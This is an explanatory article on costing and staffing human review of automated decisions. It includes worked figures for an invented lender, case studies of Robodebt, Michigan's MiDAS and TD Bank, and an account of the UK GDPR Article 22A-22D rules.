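# Budgeting for human oversight of automated decisions in organisations

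## What human oversight consists of and what it costs

Human oversight of automated decisions is the work people do to check, correct and, where necessary, stop software that makes or recommends decisions about other people. Lenders use such software to score loan applicants, employers to rank candidates, and public bodies to select benefit claims for fraud checks. The organisation that uses the software is called the deployer. Some deployers build their own tools, while others buy them from a vendor, whose invoice doesn't cover the staff who check the results. The deployer has to budget for those staff itself.

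In 2024, 1% of UK businesses that handle digitised personal data reported using automated decision-making, as did 10% of the large ones, according to survey data in the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment. The ICO, or Information Commissioner's Office, is the UK's data protection regulator and became the Information Commission on 30 September 2026 (ICO, 2026). Finance is well ahead of the average: 75% of UK financial firms used AI in 2024, and 55% of their AI applications involved some automated decision-making, though only 2% of those uses were fully autonomous. The overall totals are low partly because many organisations, the ICO notes, class their systems as "decision support", which the survey data doesn't count.

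### Automated decisions and decision support

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes without meaningful human involvement. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as one example. (ADM stands for automated decision-making, and the UK GDPR is the UK's main data protection law.) A model calculates a score from the applicant's answers and credit file, and if the score is below the lender's threshold, the software refuses the application before anyone at the lender has seen it.

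Decision support is software output that a person weighs with other information before deciding. In the ICO's example, a clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and the HR manager reviews the records before deciding whether to issue a warning.

The same software can fall on either side of this line, depending on what the person using it does. An HR manager who issued a warning for every flag without opening the records would be rubber-stamping, which means approving the tool's output without examining the case. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, calls human decisions of this kind "quasi-automation", a term from a 2019 article by Ben Wagner. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives the example of a tool that Durham police introduced in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk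 of reoffending. Officers kept the final say on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool. The evidence is thin, since the EDPS relies on a press report and officers may have agreed with the tool because it was often right. Automation bias is a narrower failing, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it.

A reviewer is the employee or contractor who checks the tool's output and can change it. A reviewer overrides the tool by replacing its output with a different decision. Reviewers need the power to do this in practice as well as in their job description. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Client advisers had the formal authority to change its classifications, but the EDPS reports that they had too many cases, too little training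 and no clear rules on when to override, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade it.

### Three kinds of oversight

Human involvement is a person's part in a decision before it takes effect. At a lender, an underwriter reads the application, looks at the score and decides. UK law attaches extra safeguards to significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement, and the ICO wants that involvement in every case. If a lender spot-checks one application in twenty, the other nineteen are still automated decisions. The cost therefore rises in proportion to the number of decisions, so a tool that scores twice as many people needs twice as many hours of human involvement. The obvious way to reduce the cost is to send fewer decisions to people, for instance by letting the tool approve applications on its own and leaving refusals to staff.

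Human intervention happens when a person who has received an automated decision asks for a review, and someone at the deployer looks at the case again, with the power to change the result. The cost depends on how many people ask, which the deployer cannot schedule. Under the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the deployer has one month to act on a request, and up to two more if the request is complex or the person has made several. A review will usually take longer than a routine check, because the reviewer has to consider the original data and any new evidence the person sends in. The ICO warns that incomplete or unclear explanations lead people to use their rights unnecessarily, so spending a few days on the wording of refusal letters may reduce requests and save a good deal of reviewing time.

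The third kind is monitoring, in which staff watch the system as a whole. They sample past decisions, track error and override rates, and halt the tool if they suspect a fault affecting many cases. Much of the cost is fixed, since an auditor needs about as long to understand a tool that makes 10,000 decisions a year as one that makes 100,000. The cost per decision therefore falls as volume rises. The EDPS accepts sampling where volumes are too high to check every case, but points out that it happens after the harm may have occurred and does not protect people whose cases fall outside the sample. The ICO also rules out spot checks as a form of human intervention, because the person affected has not asked for them. A deployer that owes people human involvement or intervention cannot meet that duty by monitoring.

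All of this ICO guidance is a draft, and details may change. The ICO (2026) took comments on it until 29 May 2026. The guidance applies to deployers that build their own tools as well as to those that buy them (ICO, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026).

### The cost items

A budget for oversight has eight lines: reviewers' time, training, second reviews, case records and screens, appeals, correction of past errors, management, and audit. The most itemised official source for these is the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). The EDPS wrote it for EU institutions to assess themselves, not as a test of legal compliance, and it includes no prices. The EDPS also says oversight should be proportionate to risk, so a low-stakes tool may need only part of the list.

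Official cost figures are hard to find. The ICO's impact assessment lists one-off costs for organisations that use automated decisions (risk assessments, policies, contracts, systems) and ongoing ones (checks on suppliers, fairness testing, record keeping, requests from the public). It gives a figure only for reading the guidance, which takes one manager 3 hours 10 minutes at £35 an hour, or £111 per organisation. The ICO calls this a lower bound. Deployers have to estimate the other costs from staff hours.

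*Reviewers' time* is the cost of paying people to read cases. Several of the EDPS's recommendations are sensible but raise this cost by reducing the number of cases a reviewer gets through in a paid day: a maximum workload for each shift, no other tasks during oversight, and cool-down periods for people who make high-stakes or distressing decisions.

*Training* covers what the tool can and cannot do, automation bias, and practice on cases where the tool is known to have failed. It has to be repeated, because an update to the tool can make earlier training obsolete. Subject knowledge adds to the cost. For example, a person who checks credit scores needs to understand credit, and people who do are paid more than general administrative staff.

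*Second reviews* apply what the EDPS calls the four-eyes principle, under which more than one person independently checks a decision with legal effects or a high impact on someone's rights. The second person can confirm or challenge the first person's result, or the two can work in parallel without seeing each other's answers. Parallel review prevents the first answer from influencing the second, but both people have to read the full file. Either way, the deployer needs someone to settle disagreements.

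*Case records and screens* are mostly a software expense. Reviewers need to see the relevant data, the reasons for the tool's output and some measure of its confidence, and they need an override button that is easy to find. The ICO wants a record of how the human took part in each case, and the EDPS wants every override recorded and analysed. If the vendor's product cannot do this, the deployer pays for changes to it or for staff to keep notes by hand.

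*Appeals* need people to receive requests, gather the file, obtain a fresh review and explain the result in writing. The ICO also expects deployers to study the outcomes, since a high rate of changed decisions may point to a fault in the tool.

*Correction of past errors* is the least predictable budget line, so a contingency reserve suits it better than a fixed sum. When a review finds a faulty rule or a bad data feed, the same fault has probably affected earlier applicants, and someone has to find them, reopen their cases and correct the errors. A deployer that never checks past decisions will not see this expense, and the ICO observes that the cost of a mistake often falls on the individual.

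*Management* covers the person who runs the rota, handles escalations and reports the figures to senior staff. *Audit* covers internal checks of the decision logs and, on the EDPS's list, an independent outside audit that examines the reviewers' role as well as the software. A useful figure for both is the catch rate, the share of the tool's wrong outputs that reviewers notice and correct. Managers can estimate it by planting known errors among live cases, though these also take up reviewers' time.

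Spending more on these budget lines does not make up for a bad tool. In the EDPS's view, a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly should not be used until its owner has fixed it.

### An invented lender

The example of an invented UK lender shows how to estimate the largest of these costs in hours and pounds. All the figures are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, and a real deployer should replace them with its own.

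| Item | Figure | How it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Applications a year | 120,000 | Assumption |
| Refusals by the tool | 30,000 | One application in four |
| Wrong refusals | 1,800 | 6% of refusals |
| Cost of one reviewer a year | £50,000 | Salary plus overheads |
| Hours at work per reviewer | 1,650 | 220 days of 7.5 hours |
| Hours available for cases | 1,250 | After 400 hours of other duties |
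| Review hours per reviewer | 1,000 | 80% of 1,250 |

A refusal is wrong if the lender, knowing the full facts, would have granted the loan under its own policy. Real lenders do not know how many of their refusals are wrong, because a refused applicant never gets the loan and nobody finds out whether they would have repaid it. Estimating the number usually requires people to decide a sample of refusals afresh. The tool will also approve some bad risks, but these show up in the lender's accounts as missed payments, and the example leaves them out.

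With human involvement in every refusal, the lender's staff review 30,000 cases a year, or 2,500 a month. With human intervention, they review only the refusals that applicants contest, and some of the 1,800 wrongly refused applicants will never contest theirs. If the lender monitors a tenth of its refusals, a rate that the EDPS gives as an example, staff read 3,000 files and can expect to find at most about 180 wrong refusals. The other 1,620 wrongly refused applicants stay refused. Reviewers also see nearly sixteen correct refusals for every wrong one, and the EDPS warns that people who rarely meet an error tend to become less vigilant.

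The table's last rows depend on how a reviewer spends the year. The 220 days are what remains after weekends, leave, public holidays and sickness. Training, meetings, breaks and administration then take 400 hours, a little under two hours of each working day. The final deduction is for occupancy, the share of the remaining time in which a reviewer has a case open. Applications arrive unevenly, so if the lender planned for every hour to be full, reviewers would have no spare time to clear the queue after a busy week and would be tempted to read less. Planning for 80% occupancy allows some slack and leaves 1,000 review hours.

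Each of those hours costs £50. Dividing the same £50,000 by the 1,650 hours at work gives about £30, which is too low. A manager who plans with the larger number of hours will hire three people for work that needs five, even if the estimate of minutes per case is correct.

The £50,000 is easier to check. The ICO adds 22% to wages for non-wage costs, and on that basis the lender pays a salary of about £41,000. If the £50,000 also covered recruitment, equipment and software licences, the salary would be lower. The hours are less certain than the salary. If other duties took 500 hours a year instead of 400, each reviewer would provide 920 review hours, and each hour would cost about £54.

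## Why organisations leave human review unfunded

A lender's accounts show a reviewer's salary every month but not the wrong refusals the reviewer corrects, because nobody keeps a list of the loans an unchecked tool would have refused by mistake. Review is therefore easy to cut, and the public record of three large failures shows how this happens. Robodebt was an Australian government scheme for recovering overpaid welfare benefits. MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, decided whether people on unemployment benefit in the US state of Michigan had committed fraud. TD Bank, the American arm of a Canadian bank, used software to look for money laundering in its customers' transactions. Because all three cases ended in court, they don't show how common underfunding is.

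### Reviewers' pay is the saving

The business case for an automated tool usually compares its price with the value of the staff time it frees. At the invented lender, taking one reviewer off the payroll saves £50,000 a year. A manager who proposes the tool and also asks for five reviewers to check it has to subtract £250,000 a year from the promised saving. A rival proposal without reviewers then looks better, so the organisation can end up with no reviewers even if everyone acts in good faith.

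The savings promised from Australia's Robodebt scheme depended on having fewer officers look at files. Staff of the Department of Human Services, which paid the country's benefits, proposed the scheme to two ministers in February 2015. That May the government adopted it in a package that it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through the measure that became Robodebt. These details come from the overview of the Royal Commission's final report on the scheme, available on the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023). The commission, a public inquiry, began in August 2022 with a budget of about A$30 million, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA.

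Before Robodebt, the department's officers checked about 20,000 files a year. They sometimes estimated a person's fortnightly income by averaging, but only in limited circumstances and often with the person's agreement. Robodebt automatically averaged the income of anyone who didn't supply other information that the department accepted. The commission called the removal of compliance officers critical to the predicted savings, in a passage of its report reproduced by the association Self-Employed Australia. The aim was "to reduce (and preferably obviate) human involvement" on the department's side.

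Averaging goes wrong because benefit entitlement depends on what a person earned in each fortnight. Suppose someone earns A$26,000 between July and December, loses the job, and claims benefits from January to June. If the tax record covers the whole year, averaging spreads the pay over 26 fortnights, so the person seems to have earned an undeclared A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. An officer with the payslips could see the mistake in minutes. But employing the officer would have reduced the saving, both because of the salary and because the officer would have cancelled debts that the government had already counted as income. Holmes's preface, in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes public servants going to great lengths to oblige ministers "on a quest for savings".

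Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency was short of money before it automated its claims decisions. The state's unemployment rate had peaked at 15.3% after the 2008 crisis, and by 2010 the agency owed the federal government US$3.8 billion, according to Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. State auditors had also found that the agency may have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had collected no fraud penalties for more than three years. The agency hired private vendors to build a system that would catch more fraud with less work. It wanted software to decide as many parts of the claims process as possible, according to an appeal court's account summarised in Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The system cost US$52 million, according to Bridge Michigan, a news site.

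Wyant (2012), in *Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency set to layoff 432 employees*, reported that the agency was laying off 255 permanent and 177 temporary staff, cutting its workforce from about 1,230 to about 800. The agency's spokesman put the saving at about US$35 million a year. In August 2012 staff answered fewer than a tenth of the more than a million calls to the customer service lines. MiDAS did not cause the layoffs, since it went live in October 2013 and the agency attributed them to falling unemployment. But they left the agency a third smaller when it began relying on the software for fraud decisions. Steve Gray, a law professor who later ran the agency, told Michigan Public (2015) that MiDAS had replaced human adjudicators. State officials said at the time that the system saved money.

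CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm advising the agency, had proposed that MiDAS only recommend decisions and that an examiner review each one, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's ruling in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*. Examiners would have needed a manager's approval only when they disagreed with the software, so disagreeing would have taken more time. CSG also wanted to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud. Its plan was therefore not a model of independent review, but it did include a person's time for each case, whereas the agency chose full automation.

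### Errors fall on someone else's budget

If the lender drops its reviewers, the operations team records the saving in its budget. The complaints team handles the letters, the legal team handles any claims, and the refused applicants go without a loan or pay more for one elsewhere. None of these consequences appear in the operations team's budget, so its manager has no financial reason to ask for the reviewers back.

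When MiDAS found a mismatch between a claimant's benefits and an employer's wage records, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. It issued a finding of deliberate fraud against anyone who didn't reply within 10 days online or 14 on paper, and against anyone who ticked certain multiple-choice answers, even if they said they had not meant to mislead. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan pointed out that the software had no means of judging intent. MiDAS then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of two to four times the amount. If the claimant didn't appeal within 30 days or pay, the system intercepted their tax refunds, and the agency could take part of their wages. Patti Jo Cahoo, the first-named claimant in the court case, received a bill for US$34,475, of which US$28,380 was the penalty.

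The staff who collected this money did not check whether anybody owed it. The head of the collection unit testified that she couldn't stop a collection. According to the court's later ruling, published on FindLaw as *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a separate bankruptcy unit assembled files for the state's lawyers without reviewing the fraud findings in them. When claimants phoned the collection unit to dispute a finding, its staff told them to hang up and call customer service. An unfounded penalty counted as money owed to the agency until someone overturned it.

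Warnings also got lost between units. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed the agency's policy unit, testified that he had advised against the fraud rules in MiDAS and that his advice went "unheeded". Sharon Moffet-Massey, who became director in April 2014, said she had not known of any problems with the system. The court could not tell whether Geskey had advised her or her predecessor. Moffet-Massey had automatic fraud decisions switched off around August 2015, after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often.

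The people who made the savings had often left by the time the largest bills arrived. Michigan moved Moffet-Massey to other work in January 2017 (Associated Press, 2017). Later that year the state was refunding more than US$20.8 million (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). It then agreed to a US$20 million class action settlement, which received final court approval on 29 January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024), more than eight years after the agency had stopped making fraud decisions automatically.

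Australia took longer to end Robodebt, which drew heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but continued until November 2019. The Federal Court ruled it unlawful that year. According to Bill Shorten, a minister in the government that took over in 2022, the scheme had unlawfully raised A$1.76 billion in alleged debts against some 526,000 people. Shorten was speaking about his political opponents' policy, but the Royal Commission also found it unlawful. The amount people actually paid was smaller, at more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to the AAP news report *Government agrees to robodebt inquiry recommendations*.

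Compensation for Robodebt came in two rounds. The government settled a class action in 2021 and paid out about A$112 million the following year. More than half the recipients got less than A$300, and a quarter got less than A$50, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*. In September 2024 the claimants' lawyers appealed against the settlement because further evidence had persuaded the applicants that it was unfair, according to Services Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025). In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Attorney-General Rowland said this would be the largest class action settlement in Australian history if the court approved it. The court approved it on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Legal costs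 of A$13.5 million and up to A$60 million for administration bring the total for the second settlement to as much as A$548.5 million.

| Robodebt item | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Expected saving over five years, whole package | A$1.7bn | barnoldlaw |
| Alleged debts raised | A$1.76bn | Shorten |
| Money wrongly recovered | More than A$750m | AAP |
| Costs to government agencies | A$971m | Money magazine |
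| Compensation paid in 2022 | About A$112m | Services Australia |
| Second settlement, including costs | Up to A$548.5m | Services Australia |

The last three rows add up to about A$1.63 billion, nearly as much as the package was meant to save. That total excludes refunds and cancelled debts, because the government had no right to that money. Most of the cost fell on later budgets and on a different government. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reports on six people the Royal Commission had referred for investigation. It came out in March 2026, eleven years after staff first put the idea to ministers.

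### Few people appeal

The number of complaints gives managers who don't pay for review one free signal of their tool's errors. In Michigan this signal was weak. By the state's later count, the agency's system made fraud findings in 67,739 cases between October 2013 and August 2015. Claimants resolved 4,955 of these, about 7%, through appeals. The agency finished reviewing the other 62,784 in 2017.

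The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings that the computer had made alone, and 44% of the 22,589 that the computer had started and passed to an investigator, which comes to about 44,000 reversals. It later withdrew nearly nine unappealed findings for every case that went through an appeal.

Press reports usually give a higher error rate, 93%. The Associated Press explained that this figure came from an earlier stage of the review, when the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had looked at 22,427 of about 53,600 cases. The later 85% is the better number because it covers all the computer-only cases that nobody had appealed. In most of the reversals, the agency found that claimants had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended fraud. Perhaps they should have been asked to repay the money, but they should not have faced a penalty of up to four times the sum.

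People had practical reasons for not appealing. Many had stopped claiming benefits and no longer checked the account where the agency posted its questionnaires, and others had moved. Kristen Mendyk, another claimant in the Cahoo case, said she never received notices sent to an old address and only learned of the findings when she tried to claim again in 2017. The notices gave a 30-day deadline without mentioning that a late appeal was possible for good cause. The system treated an unanswered questionnaire as an admission and the lack of an appeal as acceptance, so a claimant who never read the notices appeared to be a proven fraudster who agreed with the finding.

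The backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to a state audit reported in FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). Judges sided with the agency in only 21% of the cases that did not involve fraud. The agency had reason to doubt its decisions long before the full review, but the judges who heard the appeals had the evidence.

The invented lender could badly underestimate its error rate if it relied on complaints. If wrongly refused applicants contested their refusals at Michigan's rate, about 130 of the 1,800 would do so. A manager who saw 130 successful challenges out of 30,000 refusals would put the error rate at 0.4%, when the true figure is 6%. The number of challenges might well be lower still, since a refused borrower can try another lender.

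### The label "decision support"

An organisation that calls its tool "decision support" seems to need no extra staff, because the person who decides is already on the payroll. The finance team sees no new task, so nobody works out how long each case takes to review.

An investigator had handled each of Michigan's 22,589 mixed cases in some way, but the agency still reversed 44% of the findings. Staff who made fraud decisions used the same rules as the software, which the court called logic trees, so they would reach the same answer from the same facts. Part of the problem was that the agency averaged claimants' quarterly wages. In an earlier count, it had overturned 6,872 of the first 14,454 of these cases to go through review. It had originally averaged wages in 72% of those reversals, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress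 in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Robodebt made much the same mistake with annual income. A person with time to ring the employer could have found out what the claimant earned each week.

The label of human review also helps organisations defend automated decisions afterwards. In the Cahoo case, the two companies behind MiDAS argued that the claimants had suffered no injury because the software had not decided their cases entirely on its own. An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the findings against Mendyk, one of the claimants. But the system's log marked each change of status "batch", meaning an automatic step, and the changes happened seconds apart, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. The judge found it curious that the witness had not addressed this and let the case go ahead.

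According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), trained staff have investigated and decided every fraud case since August 2015, contacting the claimant or employer if they need more information. The agency has to pay staff for this work on each case.

### Fixed budgets and growing volume

Even an organisation that starts with enough reviewers can run short of them. Suppose the invented lender's applications rise by a quarter, from 120,000 to 150,000, and the tool still refuses one in four. Refusals rise from 30,000 to 37,500, so if the review team stays the same size, each file gets a fifth less time. The reviewers read faster, and the check becomes weaker without anyone deciding on the change or approving it.

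Robodebt's caseload grew when the software was introduced. The scheme affected 526,000 people over a little more than four years, or roughly 120,000 a year, about six times the number of files that officers used to check annually. Keeping the old standard would have taken something like six times as many officers, which would have cancelled much of the saving.

TD Bank put its limit in writing. Banks in the United States must have a programme to detect money laundering. Software scans transactions for suspicious patterns, known as scenarios, and raises an alert when it finds one. Analysts read the alerts and decide whether to report the customer to the authorities, but the software determines which customers they look at.

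On 10 October 2024 the bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to break anti-money-laundering law and to launder money. It agreed to pay the US Department of Justice more than US$1.8 billion, and penalties from other regulators brought the total to about US$3 billion. According to the department, senior executives enforced what the bank called a "flat cost paradigm", under which the budget could not rise from year to year even as profits and risks grew. The bank made no substantive changes to its monitoring between 2014 and 2022, and it left whole classes of payment unmonitored, including domestic electronic transfers and most cheques. Between January 2018 and April 2024 about US$18.3 trillion of transactions, 92% of the total by volume, went unmonitored, and three money-laundering networks moved more than US$670 million through the bank's accounts.

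A cap like this reduces the tool's coverage as well as the number of analysts, because each new scenario produces more alerts that somebody has to read. A bank that cannot hire more analysts therefore has a reason not to add scenarios. The shortage of staff may then be hard to see, because a tool that misses most transactions sends the analysts fewer cases, and a manager who judges staffing by the length of the queue could conclude that the team is large enough.

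The cap does not explain everything the bank did wrong, since some employees took bribes to help launderers.

### What organisations say they check

Surveys give a more positive picture. In a UK government survey, 84% of AI adopters said they check the outputs. The three cases could therefore be rare exceptions, and in many everyday uses somebody probably does check. People usually read a chatbot's draft email before sending it, and writing emails and summaries is a much more common use than deciding on someone's benefits.

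But the figure only covers whether a check takes place, and the outcomes in the cases above depended on how good the check was. In 2014 Michigan's agency could have said truthfully that investigators saw some of its computer's fraud findings, yet 44% of the findings they saw were not upheld when reviewed again. A yes from an organisation doesn't show how many outputs staff read, how long they spend or whether they can change the result. The person who fills in a survey is often a manager rather than a reviewer. That manager may be describing the policy, and most managers would rather say yes than no. To learn more from the same respondents, researchers would have to ask for numbers: how many outputs the tool produced last month, how many a person opened, and how many they changed.

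Spending figures would be harder to inflate, but the few that are public mostly concern repairing services. Rishworth, a former Australian social services minister, cited an extra A$228 million for front-line service in 2023–24 at Services Australia, which now runs the payments system, and A$1 billion in additional funding since October 2022. AAP quoted a minister saying that the government had created thousands of permanent public service jobs to put "the 'human' back into human services". Neither funding figure separates staff who review automated decisions from staff who answer phones.

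The 2026 settlement shows more clearly what late review costs. Up to A$60 million of it covers administration, including checking the claims of people who choose an individual assessment over a fixed payment. Services Australia says individual payments will start in mid-2028, so reviewers will still be reading individual files almost nine years after Robodebt stopped.

### When leaving review unfunded can be rational

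Some organisations may be right not to pay for review. At the invented lender, spending ten minutes on each of the 30,000 refusals a year would take 5,000 hours, or five reviewers at a total cost of £250,000. If they caught all 1,800 wrong refusals, each correction would cost about £139. Reviewers miss errors, though, and if they caught only half, each correction would cost about £278. A lender that makes less on a typical loan than a correction costs would lose money by checking. A one-off payment to improve the model might also prevent more wrong refusals than a permanent team would find.

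This argument is sound for the lender's own profit, but it leaves out legal claims and penalties, as well as the harm a wrong refusal does to the applicant, who has no say in the calculation. If a serious failure would cost the lender £5 million, saving £250,000 a year on review only makes sense when the chance of that failure is below 5% a year. Few managers have an estimate of that chance, and the people who save the money are usually not the people who would pay the £5 million.

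Michigan's finances lend the argument some support. The refunds and the settlement came to about US$41 million, not much more than the US$35 million that the 2012 layoffs saved each year. An official concerned only with the agency's cash might have found that acceptable. But checking fraud cases would have needed only a small part of the dismissed workforce. If an examiner had spent two hours on each of the 40,195 computer-only findings, and had 1,000 hours a year for casework like a reviewer at the invented lender, the work would have taken about 80 years of staff time. At the roughly US$81,000 per person that the layoffs saved, it would have cost some US$6.5 million, a third of the settlement alone. The estimate is rough, because the 432 people laid off included part-time staff. It also assumes that examiners were free to depart from the logic trees, since following the same rules for two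 more hours would have led them to the same wrong answers.

Another flaw in the cost argument is that it treats errors as scattered at random, with each missed one doing a little harm. Software applies the same rule to everyone, so a faulty rule fails for everyone it affects. This makes errors cheap to find as well as expensive to leave alone. With 85% of the computer-only findings wrong, an examiner who reopened three at random would have had a better than 99% chance of finding at least one bad decision. At the lender, where 6% of refusals are wrong, checking 50 files would give about a 95% chance, provided the reader recognises a mistake on sight. At ten minutes a file, that takes a little over eight hours and costs about £420.

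If a lender reads those 50 files and finds few errors, it can reasonably decide that a full review team isn't worth £250,000, provided the law allows it. Michigan's agency had no such basis for its choice. Bridge Michigan reports that the state later acknowledged it had failed to have a person double-check the computer's conclusions.

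## Which decisions a person must take or review

The lender could save £250,000 a year by doing without reviewers where the law allows it. UK law does so for loan refusals, provided that a refused applicant can get a person to look at the case afterwards. Some other decisions must be made by a person from the start. For example, an EU directive that member states must put into national law by 2 December 2026 will require a person to make the decision when a delivery platform closes a courier's account. A deployer needs a list of its decisions, with the legal duty for each, before it can work out how many reviewers to pay for.

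### Listing the decisions

To find its automated decisions, an organisation does better to ask each department whom it refuses, ranks, suspends, charges more or dismisses than to start from the IT department's software register. Whoever compiles the list can then trace each outcome back to what produced it. The register is a poor starting point because people who use a tool often don't think of it as deciding anything. Most employers who spoke to the ICO for its 2026 report on recruitment described their tools as decision support, but the evidence in the report's chapter *Meaningful human involvement* suggested otherwise.

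Each row needs the number of decisions a year, the software's output, the supplier of any score used in it, the kinds of personal data involved and the country where the people live. It also needs a description of what staff do before the outcome takes effect, based on watching someone work or on the system's logs, since a procedure manual records only what managers intended. In Michigan, the system's log cast doubt on an agency witness's account of who had made the fraud findings.

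A single product can take up several rows in the list of decisions. A loan tool may approve applications, refuse them and set the interest rate, and other software may later raise the customer's credit limit or freeze the account on suspicion of fraud. The list usually gets shorter once the compiler sorts the decisions by how much they affect people. The ICO cites the Public Law Project, a legal charity, which counted at least 55 automated tools in UK public authorities, ten of which make decisions that affect legal rights or entitlements or have similarly significant effects.

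### The UK tests

The UK rules for most organisations are in Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* added. They have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. They don't apply to earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The old Article 22 banned significant automated decisions, with a few exceptions. The regulator describes the change as a move to "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to the law-firm blog Inside Privacy.

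The new rules apply to an entry on the list only if the software makes a significant decision about a person and nobody has a meaningful part in taking it.

To judge whether a system has made a decision, the ICO looks for some evaluation of personal information. A shop's payment system that rejects a certain type of card is applying a rule that a manager set in advance, so it isn't making a decision. A lettings platform that analyses someone's rental history and landlords' ratings before blocking a lease is making one. So is a loan tool that scores applicants, even if a manager chose the pass mark, because the score is an evaluation of the applicant. A rule that nobody under 18 can borrow is closer to the payment system's rule.

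A significant decision has a legal effect on the person or a similarly significant one. Refusing a benefit, a visa or a licence has a legal effect. To judge whether another effect is similarly significant, the ICO suggests looking at the impact on someone's finances, job, health, education, housing, reputation or access to essential services. A film recommendation normally doesn't qualify. The same decision can be trivial for one person and serious for another, so a deployer that can't reliably tell the two groups apart should apply the safeguards to everybody.

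Most of the difficulty lies in whether human involvement is meaningful. Under the draft guidance, a reviewer should assess every decision while it can still change, have the authority to alter it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take account of the data behind the result. Designing the tool doesn't count, because that work is finished before anyone applies, and neither does entering the data. Article 22A adds that anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using software to evaluate a person's characteristics or predict their behaviour. Reviewers find a complex profile hard to explain or challenge, so the more a decision depends on one, the harder it is to claim that the reviewer's involvement was meaningful.

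Under the same Act, the intelligence services' decisions fall outside the equivalent rules if the process gives a person an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the result. Unlike a bank or an employer, an intelligence service can rely on that opportunity even if nobody used it.

These boundaries may change. Under Article 22D, a minister can make regulations, with the approval of both Houses of Parliament, that set whether a particular arrangement counts as meaningful involvement or that add to the safeguards. A deployer whose staffing depends on a borderline reading of the rules therefore puts next year's budget at risk as well as this year's.

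The guidance is also unfinished. In July 2026, after the consultation had closed, the ICO's *Technology* page, which lists guidance in development, still showed it at the drafting stage, with the final version due in "Winter 2026". No final version seems to have appeared since. The ICO is keeping the previous guidance available until the final version is published, although the previous guidance predates the new articles.

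The law firm Burges Salmon (2026) reported that regulations in force from 12 May 2026 require the regulator to prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, and expected the code later that year. That now looks optimistic. *ICO Launches Call For Evidence On Agentic AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, reports that on 8 October 2026 the regulator opened a call for evidence on AI agents that will feed into the code, with responses accepted until 20 November. Deployers setting a budget for 2027 will probably have to work from the Act and the draft.

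### A reviewer in every case, or safeguards afterwards

For most significant decisions, a UK deployer can have a reviewer consider every case before the outcome takes effect, which takes the decision outside Articles 22B and 22C. Alternatively, it can leave the decision to software and provide four safeguards: information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention, and a way to contest the result.

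Every affected person receives information as a safeguard, whether or not they complain. It must be more specific than a general privacy notice. According to the ICO, a loan applicant might need to know which data the lender used, what period the data covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified. The deployer should also disclose whether another organisation's data influenced the result, and must explain how to challenge the decision when it gives the decision. Software can write most of this, but only if it records the factors behind each outcome and a staff member understands those factors well enough to check the wording.

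People usually make representations, ask for human intervention and contest the decision in the same letter or phone call, so one team can handle all three. The one-month limit in the draft guidance runs from the day the request arrives. If a complex case needs the extra two months, the deployer must explain why within the first month, so someone has to look at the case before then.

Safeguards cost less than human involvement for any high-volume tool, because far fewer people object than receive a decision. But involvement also reaches people who would never object, and most of Michigan's claimants never did.

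A deployer whose reviewers rubber-stamp decisions is in the worst position, because it is taking automated decisions without knowing it. It has probably set up no explanations and no route for challenges, so it pays for reviewers and still breaks the law. A sensible precaution is to let people challenge a decision even where a reviewer has taken part. This adds little expense, since the route costs money only when someone uses it, and it protects the deployer if some of its reviews turn out to be rubber-stamping.

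A significant decision that uses special category data (health, ethnic origin, religion and similar) can be automated only if the person has given explicit consent to the use of all the data behind the decision, or if a contract or the law makes the decision necessary and there is also a substantial public interest. Deployers can use such data without noticing, for example when a bank statement shows payments to a clinic or a trade union.

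A deployer's legal ground for using the data can also determine whether a person must review a decision before it takes effect. The UK GDPR now has a ground called "recognised legitimate interest", which covers purposes the law has already approved as being in the public interest, such as preventing crime. A deployer using it doesn't have to weigh its own interests against the individual's, but Article 22B rules out automated significant decisions that rely on it, even partly. A bank that used this ground to freeze suspicious accounts would need a reviewer to consider each freeze before it took effect. If it relied on ordinary legitimate interests and did the weighing, it could let software freeze the accounts and have staff review the freezes that customers contest. The lawyer who picks the ground may not realise that it also affects how many people the fraud team needs.

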